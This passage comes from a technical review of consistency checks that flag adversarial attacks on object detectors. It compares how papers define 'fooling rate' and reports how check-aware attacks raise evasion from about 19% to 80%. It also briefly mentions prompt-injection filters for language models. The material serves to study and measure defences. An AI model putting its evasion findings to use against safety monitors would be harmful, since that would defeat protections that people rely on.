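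SCENE-BERT also relies on co-occurrence but does much better than the baseline, partly because it uses position. When Yin and colleagues ignored the grid cells and scored only the labels, the AUC on VOC fell for all three kinds of attack. They also left out pictures with a single object, which the baseline had to handle.

Much of SCEME's success comes from appearance rather than context. Li and colleagues tested a version whose auto-encoders received only the appearance description r. For mislabelling attacks, it scored 0.866 on VOC and 0.901 on COCO, compared with 0.938 and 0.959 for the full profile. For hiding attacks on VOC, context added only 0.005. They point out that r already contains some context, because the detector's deeper layers draw on most of the picture. Even so, a flag from SCEME doesn't necessarily mean a person would find the scene odd.

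Yin and colleagues also show the opposite. SCEME missed a bird reported as a boat and a horse reported as a dining table, while SCENE-BERT caught both. They suspect that SCEME's auto-encoders gave too much weight to how the objects looked.

Both papers include Feature Squeeze, a check that ignores context. It reduces the number of colours, smooths the picture and tests whether the model's answer changes. For mislabelling on VOC with Faster R-CNN, it scored 0.724 in the experiments of Li and colleagues but only 0.53 in those of Yin and colleagues. Li and colleagues altered only the attacked object and scored regions, while Yin and colleagues altered the whole picture and scored pictures. The two groups also adapted Feature Squeeze to detectors differently. SCEME's score barely changed between the two papers, so a change of set-up doesn't affect every check equally.

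### Hidden objects and lone objects

A hiding attack removes a label from the list but leaves the links between the remaining labels unchanged. If every pair in the original list was linked, every pair in the shorter list is too, so the co-occurrence graph can't detect a hiding attack on any picture whose original list passed.

SCENE-BERT can in principle detect that something is missing. Yin and colleagues give the example of a watch, which normally appears on a person or a table and looks out of place without either. But hiding one person in a group hardly changes the context, and SCENE-BERT's AUC on COCO's crowded pictures was only 0.55, close to guessing. Feature Squeeze did better on those pictures, with an AUC of 0.74 for Faster R-CNN and 0.60 for YOLO.

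On VOC, where pictures contain fewer objects, SCENE-BERT scored 0.74 for hiding attacks. Short sentences may account for some of that score. If an attack hides one of two objects, the sentence has only one word left and no others to predict it from. Yin and colleagues excluded pictures with only one object, so one-word sentences were probably rare among the clean pictures, and a low consistency score for them would look like successful detection.

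SCEME avoids this problem because it does not rely on the final list. The first stage of Faster R-CNN usually still proposes a region around the hidden object, and the attack works by making the second stage classify that region as background. SCEME can then test whether the region resembles background. Li and colleagues report that the detector proposed no region around the object in fewer than 1% of hiding attacks.

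Label-based checks have trouble with scenes that contain one object, whatever the attack's aim. One label forms no pairs, so the co-occurrence graph accepts a lone cow that the detector reports as a sofa, even if the cow is standing in a field. This matters most on VOC, whose pictures often show only one kind of object.

With SCEME, by contrast, single-object pictures had the highest AUC for mislabelling, at 0.927 on VOC and 0.976 on COCO. The AUC fell to 0.889 and 0.891 with four objects, then rose to 0.912 and 0.965 with six. Li and colleagues suggest that the first few extra objects make each object smaller, which leaves fewer regions on it to compare, and that relationships between objects make up for this only when there are more objects. The first part of this explanation is supported by their results on VOC, where the AUC rose from 0.830 for objects with one to three proposed regions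 to 0.950 for objects with nine to twelve.

### Checks that follow an object through a video

Video shows how each object moves, which a single picture cannot. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which predicts an object's label from the changing position and size of its box and compares this with the detector's label. It flags mismatches, such as a "person" that moves like a car. In real-world tests with displayed and projected patches, PercepGuard caught 96% of attacks on average.

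*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports a more modest result from a separate test, which included 147 altered sequences in which the detector YOLOv3 misclassified cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.781. This score isn't directly comparable to the share of attacks caught, because false alarms lower an F1 score but don't affect that share.

The most direct recent evidence on object detectors comes from *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026). Its check makes two predictions for each object, one mainly from its appearance (P_vis) and one from its motion (P_kin), and measures how far they disagree:

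E = D(P_kin ‖ P_vis) + D(P_vis ‖ P_kin)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose appearance gives 90% for "car" and 10% for "pedestrian", while motion gives 80% and 20%. E is then about 0.08. If motion instead gives 20% and 80%, E rises to about 2.5. The check raises a flag when E exceeds 0.2, a threshold that the researchers chose to keep false alarms on ordinary scenes below 5%. It then also replaces the detector's label with the one that the motion suggests.

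This restored the true label for 92.1% of mislabelled objects on the driving dataset nuScenes. PhySense, an earlier check from Yu, Li and colleagues that also combines several kinds of evidence about an object, restored 86.5%. The researchers trained the new check with YOLOv8, and it still restored more than 71% of labels when they used it with Faster R-CNN and CenterNet without retraining. The experiments covered only five labels: bicycle, bus, pedestrian, car and truck. Buses and trucks were easier to judge than bicycles and pedestrians, which move less predictably. Sharp braking by an unaltered vehicle could also briefly push E over the threshold.

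*VOGUES* follows an object's parts over time instead of only its box. It caught 96.78% of attacks on average, with a false alarm rate of 3.29%. Together, these figures are easier to interpret than an AUC or a detection rate alone.

These video checks mostly test whether one object behaves as its label suggests, so unlike the co-occurrence graph, they can judge a scene with a single object. But they can't test an object that stays hidden from the detector, because it has no box to follow and no label to check. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) compares an uncrewed boat's label with its movement, as measured by a separate sensor. The patches in its experiments hid boats from the detector but never changed their labels, so the experiments can't show whether the check would catch a patch that changes a label.

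### Checks that use a second model

A consistency check can also run a second model on the same picture and compare the two models' detections. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) pairs an object detector with a segmentation model, which marks the exact outline of each object. Two detections match if they have the same label and their boxes have an IoU above a limit such as 0.5. The check calculates the share of each model's detections that match, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight, and there are six matches, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

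On 1,000 driving pictures, all 30 pairs of models had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. But these attacks damaged the whole output, and one of them reduced a detector's mAP from 30.2 to 0.18. A targeted attack on one object would leave far less evidence. If both models agree on ten objects and an attack changes one label in the detector's list, the score falls only from 1 to 0.9, which is close to the average of 0.91 that one of the tested pairs had on unaltered pictures. The high AUCs are therefore weak evidence that the check can detect targeted mislabelling.

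Language models could in principle judge a scene using much broader knowledge than a table of label pairs. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives a language model seven frames of driving data. In one case study, the detector reports a stop sign in the first three frames and a speed limit sign from the fourth. In another, the car ahead changes into a stop sign. Both changes are easy to recognize as impossible, but individual cases can't show how often the method works or raises false alarms.

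Vision-language models have produced higher figures, but on a different task. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.91 to nearly 1 for a check trained and tested on the same kind of attack. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports catching 99.97% of successful attacks, with 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal pictures. Both checks protect CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and neither was tested on a detector's list of boxes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used CLIP to give each picture a single label, so their experiments can't show whether the check would detect one false label among several correct ones.

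A vision-language model can also be wrong about what a scene contains. *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. The models described complex traffic well but sometimes invented parts of the scene. A check built on such a model could flag a normal picture because of an object that isn't there, or accept a false label because an invented object makes it seem plausible.

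## How is a fooling rate that requires both conditions defined?

The joint fooling rate is the share of all attempted attacks that give the attacked object the target label and also get the scene past the consistency check:

joint fooling rate = attempts with target success and a passed check ÷ all attempts

Cai and colleagues used this definition in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks*, with the co-occurrence graph as the check. Target success depends only on the attacked object, but the graph check covers every label in the list. Suppose an attack makes the detector report a horse as a boat, as intended, but also makes it report a toaster in the grass. If no training picture shows a boat with a toaster, the list fails the check and the attack counts as a failure. SCEME can reject a scene in the same way, since Yin and colleagues judged each picture by its worst-scoring region.

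### Four possible outcomes

An attack can hit or miss the target label, and the check can pass or flag the scene, which gives four possible outcomes. Here is an invented set of 500 attacks:

| | Scene passes | Scene flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target success | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| No target success | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 350 | 150 | 500 |

Four rates follow from this table:

- target-only fooling rate: 420 ÷ 500 = 84%
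- bypass rate: 300 ÷ 420 = 71.4%
- overall pass rate: 350 ÷ 500 = 70%
- joint fooling rate: 300 ÷ 500 = 60%

The bypass rate is the only one that leaves out the 80 attacks that missed. This is why multiplying it by the target-only rate gives the joint rate exactly:

420/500 × 300/420 = 300/500

Any other count would cancel just as the 420 does, as long as both rates come from the same attacks and use the same matching rule. If the bypass rate came from a different set of pictures, the result would only be an estimate.

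Multiplying by the overall pass rate instead of the pass rate among successful attacks gives 84% × 70% = 58.8%, or 294 attacks instead of the correct 300. The error is small here because the check passed successful and failed attacks at similar rates (71.4% and 62.5%), but it can be much larger. Suppose 250 of the 500 attacks succeed and the check passes 100 of them, along with all 250 failed attacks. The overall pass rate is again 70%, so the product is 50% × 70% = 35%, but the true joint rate is only 20%. This second case may be more realistic for a plain attack, since a failed attack often leaves the true labels in place, and true labels usually fit together.

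Multiplying the label fooling rate by the check's overall pass rate gives the joint rate only if the check flags successful and failed attacks equally often. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found something close to this when it tested filters against prompt injection, which hides instructions in a text to hijack a language model. Between 39% and 44% of the attacks that two production filters missed would have worked, compared with 37% to 46% of those they caught. The filters evidently responded to something other than whether an attack worked. A check on object labels is less likely to behave like this, because it examines the false label that a successful attack produces.

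If a paper gives only the target-only rate and the overall pass rate, readers can still put limits on the joint rate. It can't exceed the smaller of the two, since every attack it counts must meet both conditions. It also can't be lower than their sum minus one (or zero, if that is negative). In the table, 80 attacks missed the target and the check flagged 150. Even if no attack did both, that makes 230 failures and leaves 270 successes:

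0.84 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.54

The joint rate must therefore lie between 54% and 70%. The range is narrow when either rate is close to 0% or 100%. For example, a target-only rate of 98% and a pass rate of 70% give a range of 68% to 70%, while two rates of 50% give a range of 0% to 50%.

### Two meanings of "fooling rate" from one research group

Three papers from the University of California, Riverside, with several authors in common, use "fooling rate" in two ways. Yin and colleagues (2021) use it for target success alone. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks*, by Cai and colleagues, does the same and has no separate check to pass. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks* (2022) counts an attack as successful only if it achieves both the target label and a consistent scene.

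| Paper | Name for target success alone | Name for both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, *ADC* | fooling rate | attack success rate |
| Cai and colleagues, *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks* | attack success rate, or fooling rate | not measured |
| Cai and colleagues, *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks* | not reported | context-consistent attack success rate, or fooling rate |

The term "attack success rate" is also ambiguous. Yin and colleagues introduce it late in their paper to mean the fooling rate multiplied by the bypass rate, which is the joint rate. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks* uses it to mean target success alone.

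For the 500 invented attacks, the fooling rate would be 84% under the definition in *ADC* and 60% under the one in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks*. A reader comparing the two figures might conclude that the attack had become weaker or that the object detector had become stronger. The longer name in the zero-query paper is clear enough, but its abstract and tables shorten it to "fooling rate". One table caption repeats the definition.

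### What counts as an attempt

The denominator can also vary. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on models that recognize vehicles and other targets in radar images, defines the fooling rate as the share of images the model labelled correctly before the attack that it then gets wrong. The paper credits the term to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose rate included every image and counted any change of label. If a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 60 of those, the rate is 75% when the denominator is the 80 images and 60% when it is all 100.

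The narrower version doesn't credit an attack with mistakes the model was already making. *SoK* (2024), a survey that treats attack and defence as a game, raises the same concern about ordinary success rates and compares each attack with the score that unaltered pictures would get. For targeted mislabelling, that baseline should be close to zero when the researcher picks a target label that is absent from the picture. A joint rate can also be lowered by scenes that the check would have flagged before the attack, because attempts on them are less likely to succeed but still count in the denominator.

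Repeated tries affect the rate more. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks* compares its single-try attack with one that learns whether each try worked and can retry up to five times. The repeated attack counts a picture as a success if any of its tries worked. If each try had an independent 30% chance, one try would give a joint rate of 30% and six would give 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. Both rates are legitimate, but the second describes an attacker who gets feedback and five more tries.

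### The same idea for image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers faced this problem earlier, because many proposed defences add a check that rejects suspicious pictures. They usually reported the share of altered pictures that the check caught. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, argued that this figure is insufficient, since a check doesn't need to catch an attack that has failed to fool the classifier. For example, if a check catches 90 of 100 altered pictures, one attack in ten has succeeded if the classifier mislabels all of the other ten, but none has if it labels them correctly.

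Their check tries to rebuild each picture on the assumption that the predicted label is right, and flags the picture if the rebuilt version is too far from the original. They call their measure the undetected rate. For a targeted attack it is:

R = (number of inputs with f(x′) = t and d(x′) ≤ θ) ÷ N

Here f(x′) is the classifier's label for the altered picture, t is the target label, d(x′) is the distance between the picture and its rebuilt version, θ is the threshold for flagging and N is the number of inputs. The formula gives the joint fooling rate for a model that gives each picture one label. Qin and colleagues set θ so that the check flagged 5% of normal pictures. They reported both the plain success rate and the undetected rate. One attack on handwritten digits succeeded at least 99% of the time against two models, but its undetected rate was 2% for one and 47% for the other.

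Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, call their version the attack success rate under detection. They get it by multiplication:

success under detection = attack success rate × share of attacks that the check misses

In one test, the attack fooled the classifier 49.6% of the time and the check missed 22.7% of attacks. Multiplying these rates gives an undetected rate of 11.3%, which is exact only if the 22.7% refers to successful attacks. Any wrong label counts as a success in this test, whereas the targeted undetected rate requires one particular label.

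Neither name shows how strict the check was, but the measure SR@N does. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) use it in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. SR@N is the share of targeted attacks that produce the target label and escape the check when its false alarm rate is N%. They report SR@5 because many earlier papers allowed 5% false alarms. They also report SR@50 as an extreme case, since a check that rejected half of all normal pictures would be of little use. The joint rate of Yin and colleagues is an SR@10, because they set SCEME to flag 10% of unaltered pictures. *TriScore* (2026), which studies checks for unfamiliar inputs, has a nearly identical measure called JOINT@5, except that any wrong label counts, not just a target label.

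Other researchers measure how often the defence works. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) start with the inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. The joint success rate is the share of these that the classifier mislabels after the attack and the check fails to flag. Robust accuracy is one minus that share, so the defence counts as successful if the label is correct or the check flags a wrong one.

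Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, sets a stricter standard. Under robust accuracy with detection, the defence succeeds on an input only if it passes two tests:

1. It labels the unaltered input correctly and does not flag it.
2. For every alteration within the allowed limit, it either gives the correct label or raises a flag.

The first test counts a false alarm as an error. Without it, a check that flagged everything would look perfect. The second test covers every possible alteration, while a fooling rate covers only the alterations that a particular attack produced. A published attack can therefore set an upper limit on robust accuracy, but a stronger attack might lower that limit.

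The two definitions give different results in a small example. A classifier labels 95 of 100 unaltered pictures correctly, but the check wrongly flags five of those 95. An attack then gets 40 of the remaining 90 mislabelled and past the check, and no others. Robust accuracy is 1 − 40/95, or 58%, as Yun and colleagues define it. By Tramèr's definition it is at most 50%, because the ten pictures that were mislabelled or wrongly flagged before the attack also count as failures.

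| Measure | What it counts | Out of | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected rate (Qin and colleagues) | target label, or any wrong label in the untargeted version, and no flag | all inputs | 5% in their tests |
| Success under detection (Lorenz and colleagues) | any wrong label and no flag | all inputs | not part of the definition |
| SR@N (Bryniarski and colleagues) | target label and no flag | all targeted attacks | fixed at N% |
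| Joint success rate (Yun and colleagues) | any wrong label and no flag | inputs first labelled correctly | stated beside each result |
| Robust accuracy with detection (Tramèr) | clean input correct and unflagged, and every allowed alteration correct or flagged | all inputs | counted as errors |

When a paper reports its rates separately, Tramèr adds up the possible failures to get a limit:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate)

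One defence had a false alarm rate of up to 20%, missed up to 19% of attacks and mislabelled 5% of normal pictures, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. As Tramèr notes, this limit is pessimistic because it may count the same picture twice, for instance if the classifier mislabels it and the check also flags it. An AUC alone gives no useful limit because it isn't tied to one threshold.

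### Is one number enough?

A joint rate is useful because it describes what happens to a system in use. An attacker gains little from a false label that the system rejects, or from an accepted scene in which every label is correct. *SoK* counts an attack as successful only if the attacker achieves the objective and stays undetected. Yun and colleagues likewise argue that neither the success rate nor the evasion rate alone would describe the defended system.

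A joint rate also shows the result when a change to an attack makes one condition easier to meet and the other harder. Lorenz and colleagues tested an attack on small photographs at perturbation budgets of 2, 1 and 0.5. As the budget shrank, the attack fooled the classifier less often, but the check missed a larger share of attacks. Success under detection was highest at the middle budget, at 11.3%, compared with 4.9% at the larger one and 5.8% at the smaller. Neither the classifier's fooling rate nor the check's miss rate alone would have identified the middle budget as the most serious threat.

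The main objection is that a joint rate doesn't show which condition failed. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that an SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of attacks produced the target label and the check caught none, or that all attacks produced it and the check caught 6%. The ambiguity grows as the rate falls. A joint rate of 60% might come from a detector that resists 40% of attacks and a check that catches none, or from a detector that resists none and a check that catches 40%. The owner of the first system should replace the check, but in the second system only the check is stopping attacks.

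On COCO, Yin and colleagues found that their joint rate tended to fall as pictures contained more objects. They suspect that it is harder to keep a crowded scene consistent while changing one of its labels. That is plausible, but they plotted only the product of the two rates, which would also fall if the attack produced the target label less often in crowded pictures.

A joint rate also treats all failures alike. In the table of 500 attacks, the 200 failures would look quite different to someone running the system. The 120 flagged successes would raise an alarm about a false label that the attacker intended. The 30 flagged misses would also raise an alarm, although the attacker didn't get the target label. The 50 unflagged misses would raise no alarm, but some might still be dangerous, since an attack meant to make the detector label a pedestrian as a horse may instead stop it from detecting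 the pedestrian at all.

The joint rate works best as the headline figure, with the four counts in a small table beside it. Readers can calculate the target-only, bypass, overall pass and joint rates from these counts. The false alarm rate requires a separate test on unaltered pictures.

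## What happens to published results when both conditions are required?

Requiring both conditions cuts some fooling rates from above 90% to below 20%, and it can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The clearest evidence comes from two experiments by the Riverside teams. *ADC*, by Yin and colleagues, tests SCEME, and *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks*, by Cai and colleagues, tests the co-occurrence graph.

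### Attacks that ignore SCEME and attacks that allow for it

Yin and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN at a perturbation budget of 10. They used a plain attack designed only to fool the detector and a check-aware attack designed also to get the picture past SCEME. They set SCEME's threshold so that it flagged 10% of unaltered pictures. On COCO they used only the 11 labels with the most examples.

In the table, "success" ignores SCEME's verdict, and the joint rate is the success rate multiplied by the bypass rate.

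| Dataset and aim | Success, plain | Success, check-aware | Bypass, plain | Bypass, check-aware | Joint, plain | Joint, check-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, mislabelling | 97.02% | 88.63% | 19.92% | 90.51% | 19.3% | 80.2% |
| VOC, hiding | 98.57% | 98.57% | 30.14% | 87.20% | 29.7% | 86.0% |
| VOC, appearing | 90.51% | 68.20% | 43.62% | 96.39% | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| COCO, mislabelling | 93.07% | 86.90% | 11.89% | 83.67% | 11.1% | 72.7% |
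| COCO, hiding | 97.27% | 90.82% | 11.19% | 75.52% | 10.9% | 68.6% |
| COCO, appearing | 78.13% | 66.36% | 19.35% | 86.08% | 15.1% | 57.1% |

On success alone, the check-aware attack ties with the plain attack for hiding on VOC and loses in the other five rows, by up to 22 points. It wins in all six rows on the joint rate, by 26 to 62 points.

In 1,000 mislabelling attempts on VOC, the plain attack would fool the detector about 970 times. SCEME would flag 777 of those, leaving 193 that meet both conditions. The check-aware attack would fool the detector 886 times, but SCEME would flag only 84 of those, leaving 802. A researcher who compared the attacks only by how often they fool the detector would have picked the plain one, which fails about four times out of five when SCEME is also used.

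The joint rate also changes the order of the three aims. Making the detector report an object that isn't there (an appearing attack) was the hardest aim for the plain attack on both datasets. Yet it has the highest joint rate of the three, because SCEME missed more of these attacks than of the others. This agrees with earlier results from Li and colleagues, where SCEME had its lowest AUC for appearing attacks.

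At this threshold, 90% of unaltered pictures pass SCEME's check. On VOC, 90.51% of the successful check-aware mislabelling attacks also passed. SCEME therefore flagged them about as often as unaltered pictures, so a flag gave almost no evidence of such an attack. The bypass rate for appearing attacks was 96.39%, so SCEME flagged them less often than unaltered pictures. It did somewhat better on COCO, where it flagged 16% of the successful check-aware mislabelling attacks and 24% of the hiding attacks.

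Against SCEME, the joint rate is 19% for an attacker who ignores the check and 80% for one who knows its design and parameters. The next table compares these rates with those from the grey-box test, in which the attacker had to train separate copies of the detector and the check.

| Dataset and aim | Joint rate, full access | Joint rate, grey-box |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, mislabelling | 80.2% | 81.3% |
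| VOC, hiding | 86.0% | 73.9% |
| VOC, appearing | 65.7% | 65.6% |
| COCO, mislabelling | 72.7% | 63.9% |
| COCO, hiding | 68.6% | 68.9% |
| COCO, appearing | 57.1% | 52.0% |

Keeping the parameters secret lowered the rate by about nine points for mislabelling on COCO and twelve for hiding on VOC, but made little difference in three of the six rows. In every row, the grey-box attack still did far better than the plain attack with full access.

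Bypass rates can also mislead on their own. Yin and colleagues tested a version of the check-aware attack that could alter only the pixels inside the attacked object's box. On COCO, this restriction raised the bypass rate for mislabelling from 83.67% to 88.04%, but the success rate dropped from 86.90% to 67.22%, so the joint rate fell from 72.7% to 59.2%. For hiding attacks, the success rate stayed at 90.82% and the joint rate rose from 68.6% to 73.5%, so the higher bypass rate did indicate a stronger attack.

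### Changing one label or all of them

In the zero-query study, Cai and colleagues compared attacks that aim for different lists of labels. They used 500 pictures from VOC and 500 from COCO, again with two to six objects each. They prepared each alteration on Faster R-CNN, then measured the joint rate on that detector and three others: RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox. The attacker had one attempt per picture and received no feedback.

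Every attack aimed to give the attacked object its target label. They differed in what they aimed to do with the other objects:

- give them random labels, which the paper calls the "context-agnostic" attack
- leave them alone, apart from any that overlapped the attacked object substantially
- give them labels that fit the target label, picked at random
- give them the fitting labels that seemed most likely to succeed

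The table gives joint rates at a budget of 50, the largest in the study.

| Other objects | VOC, Faster R-CNN | VOC, RetinaNet | COCO, Faster R-CNN | COCO, RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 34.0% | 29.0% | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Left alone | 60.0% | 29.8% | 71.4% | 27.0% |
| Fitting labels, picked at random | 90.0% | 46.6% | 82.2% | 29.8% |
| Fitting labels, likeliest to succeed | 92.6% | 51.2% | 85.0% | 34.0% |

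Attacks that used fitting labels did best in every column. On VOC with Faster R-CNN, the best attack met both conditions in 463 of the 500 pictures, compared with 300 when the attack left the other objects alone. The advantage was smaller on a detector that the attacker didn't have access to. On COCO with RetinaNet, even the best attack failed in about two-thirds of the pictures.

Choosing the most likely labels instead of random ones that fit the scene added only 2.6 points on VOC with Faster R-CNN, a difference of 13 pictures that could be due to chance. But across four detectors and five budgets on VOC, the most likely labels did better in 19 of 20 cases and tied in the other, so the benefit is probably real, though usually small.

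### A weak baseline

The paper's main comparison is with a "context-agnostic" attack, which gives the other objects random labels. The name suggests an attacker who ignores the rest of the scene, but such an attacker would probably change only the object that matters, as the plain attack in *ADC* does. Random labels disrupt the scene more. On Faster R-CNN, they had a fooling rate of 34.0% on VOC, against 60.0% when the other objects were left alone.

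The likely reason is that random labels create more new pairs, any of which may lack a link in the graph and fail the check. Suppose a picture has four objects with different labels, all linked to one another, and two labels picked at random have a 70% chance of a link. If the attack changes only one object's label, the new label forms three new pairs, and the chance that all three have links is 0.7³, or 34%. If all four labels are new, there are six new pairs, and the chance falls to 0.7⁶, or 12%. These figures treat the pairs as independent, though in real scenes they are not.

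The choice of baseline changes how large the paper's improvement looks:

| Gain of the best attack at a budget of 50 | Over random labels | Over leaving the others alone |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 58.6 points | 32.6 points |
| VOC, RetinaNet | 22.2 points | 21.4 points |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 29.8 points | 13.6 points |
| COCO, RetinaNet | 10.2 points | 7.0 points |

On COCO with Faster R-CNN, more than half of the apparent gain disappears. The paper's tables include the better baseline, but only as the starting point of an attack with several attempts, so readers can easily miss it.

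Random labels aren't always the weaker baseline. On the three detectors that the attacker didn't have, leaving the other objects alone did better than random labels in 12 of 15 comparisons on VOC but in only 6 of 15 on COCO. With Libra R-CNN on COCO, random labels did better at every budget. Many of these differences are small. With 500 pictures, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about four points, so the gap between 29.0% and 29.8% on RetinaNet is too small to be meaningful.

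When Cai and colleagues prepared the attacks on Libra R-CNN instead, leaving the other objects alone beat random labels on all four detectors at all five budgets. On Libra R-CNN itself, at a budget of 50, the joint rates were 30.6% with random labels, 63.0% with the other objects left alone, and 90.4% and 92.2% with fitting labels. The weak baseline is therefore a problem mainly for the results on the detector the attacker used, where the paper's claimed gains are largest.

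### How much did the check cost each attack?

The tables in the zero-query study omit the target-only fooling rate, so readers can't tell from them why an attack failed. Two of the paper's examples count as zero in the joint rate for different reasons. In one, an attack with random labels made RetinaNet classify a chair as a dog, as intended, but also made it classify two other chairs as a bus and a bird. The attempt failed because the graph doesn't include that combination. In the other, an attack with labels chosen to fit the scene was meant to turn a horse into a cat, but the detector classified it as a sheep, so the attempt failed regardless of the consistency check.

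The joint rate sets a lower limit on how often an attack produces the target label. On VOC with Faster R-CNN at a budget of 50, the best attack must have produced the target label in at least 92.6% of pictures. For the random-label attack, the limit is 34.0%. Its actual target success could be anywhere from 34.0% to 100%, so also requiring a consistent scene could have lowered its fooling rate by anywhere from 0 to 66 points.

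The results at smaller budgets offer a clue. The table shows joint rates on VOC with Faster R-CNN.

| Other objects | Budget 10 | Budget 20 | Budget 30 | Budget 40 | Budget 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 30.4% | 35.2% | 35.4% | 36.8% | 34.0% |
| Left alone | 48.2% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 64.2% | 60.0% |
| Fitting labels, picked at random | 65.2% | 87.4% | 91.6% | 92.0% | 90.0% |

A larger budget usually makes it easier to produce the target label. Doubling the budget from 10 to 20 raised the fooling rate by 22 points for the attack with fitting labels but by only 5 points for the one with random labels, whose rate then stayed near 35%. The simplest explanation is that the random-label attack often produced the target label in a scene that failed the consistency check. If so, the check accounts for most of the gap between the attacks.

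This remains an inference. Labels that fit the scene might also help the attack change how the attacked object is classified, because detectors use information from the surrounding picture. Part of the gap would then exist even without a consistency check. The target-only rates would have settled the question, and Cai and colleagues must have had the information to calculate them, since they had to establish target success for every attempt.

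### Random changes without a check

An earlier study, *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks*, reported target success alone, with no consistency check. Cai and colleagues compared a plain attack on one object with attacks that also changed or added other objects. The table shows target-only fooling rates at a budget of 10.

| Other objects | VOC, Faster R-CNN | VOC, RetinaNet | COCO, Faster R-CNN | COCO, RetinaNet |
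|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 40.0% | 13.8% | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| Random changes | 52.4% | 19.4% | 40.2% | 11.2% |
| Fitting changes | 55.8% | 22.6% | 41.2% | 12.0% |

Random changes to other objects raised the fooling rate by 12.4 points on VOC with Faster R-CNN, and making those changes fit the target label added only another 3.4 points. Across all eight detectors in the VOC test at this budget, the average rate rose from 24.9% to 35.3% with random changes and to 38.3% with fitting ones. About three-quarters of the increase came from changes that ignored whether the objects belonged together.

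Two attacks rank in the opposite order from the zero-query study. Randomly changing the other objects worked better than leaving them alone when there was no check, but much worse on the same detector when the co-occurrence graph was applied. This would be expected if random changes help produce the target label but also make the scene implausible.

The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the studies differ in more than the check. The earlier study prepared its alterations on two detectors at once and could add objects to the picture. It also allowed up to six attempts per picture for the attacks with random or fitting changes, but only one for the plain attack. These attempts began by changing the attacked object alone and stopped at the first success, so the extra attempts could only raise the success rate. If each attempt had a 40% chance of success, two independent attempts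 would succeed at least once 64% of the time, compared with 52.4% for random changes. Repeated attempts on the same picture are not independent, but they could still explain much or all of the gain.

The rates show how much the two studies' set-ups differ. For the attack that left other objects alone, on VOC with Faster R-CNN at a budget of 10, the target-only rate in the earlier study is 40.0%, and the joint rate in the zero-query study is 48.2%. On COCO, the figures are 29.0% and 47.2%. Within one experiment, the joint rate could not exceed the target-only rate, so subtracting one study's figure from the other's would wrongly imply that the consistency check raises the fooling rate.

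The earlier study's comparison of random and fitting changes is fairer, since both attacks had the same number of attempts. Fitting changes did better in 46 of 48 combinations of detector, budget and dataset, usually by a few points. This supports the idea that a consistent scene helps a little with achieving the target label, so the consistency check may not account for the whole gap in the zero-query study.

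### Later studies

Few later studies report a joint rate for targeted mislabelling on newer object detectors. The closest in purpose is *GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which aimed for scenes in which both the labels and the layout look plausible. It introduces its own consistency measures, designed to mimic checks stricter than co-occurrence, and reports that they agreed well with people's judgements of the results.

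Their main result for attacks on a single chosen object is an average relative improvement of about 30% over the best earlier methods. The joint fooling rate can't be worked out from this figure alone, because a rise from 20% to 26% and a rise from 60% to 78% are both 30% improvements, though the risks are very different. Bao and colleagues also chose their cases differently from the Riverside teams, attacking the object with the largest box among those detected with a confidence above 0.85. They selected target labels by how far their meaning was from the labels in the picture, after finding that the choice of object and label strongly affected the results. In two of their three tasks, the attacker asks only for one or more objects of a given kind and doesn't specify which object to change, so the joint fooling rate doesn't apply without a new definition of success.

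More recent work on detectors tends to report fooling and evasion separately. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied a planted fault in YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 that an ordinary arrangement of objects triggers, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead. In one version, the detector then labels the person as a stop sign. They report success rates above 97% in difficult conditions and say that the faulty models evaded three defences. However, those defences look for planted faults and don't check whether the reported objects fit together. The success rates therefore don't show whether a consistency check would accept a stop sign directly under an umbrella.

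Chen and colleagues' check compares a detector with a segmentation model. They also tested an attack that took this check into account. The table shows the results for one pair of models at a budget of 16. A lower mAP means more damage, and a lower consistency score makes an attack easier to catch.

| Pictures | Detector's mAP | Segmentation model's mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
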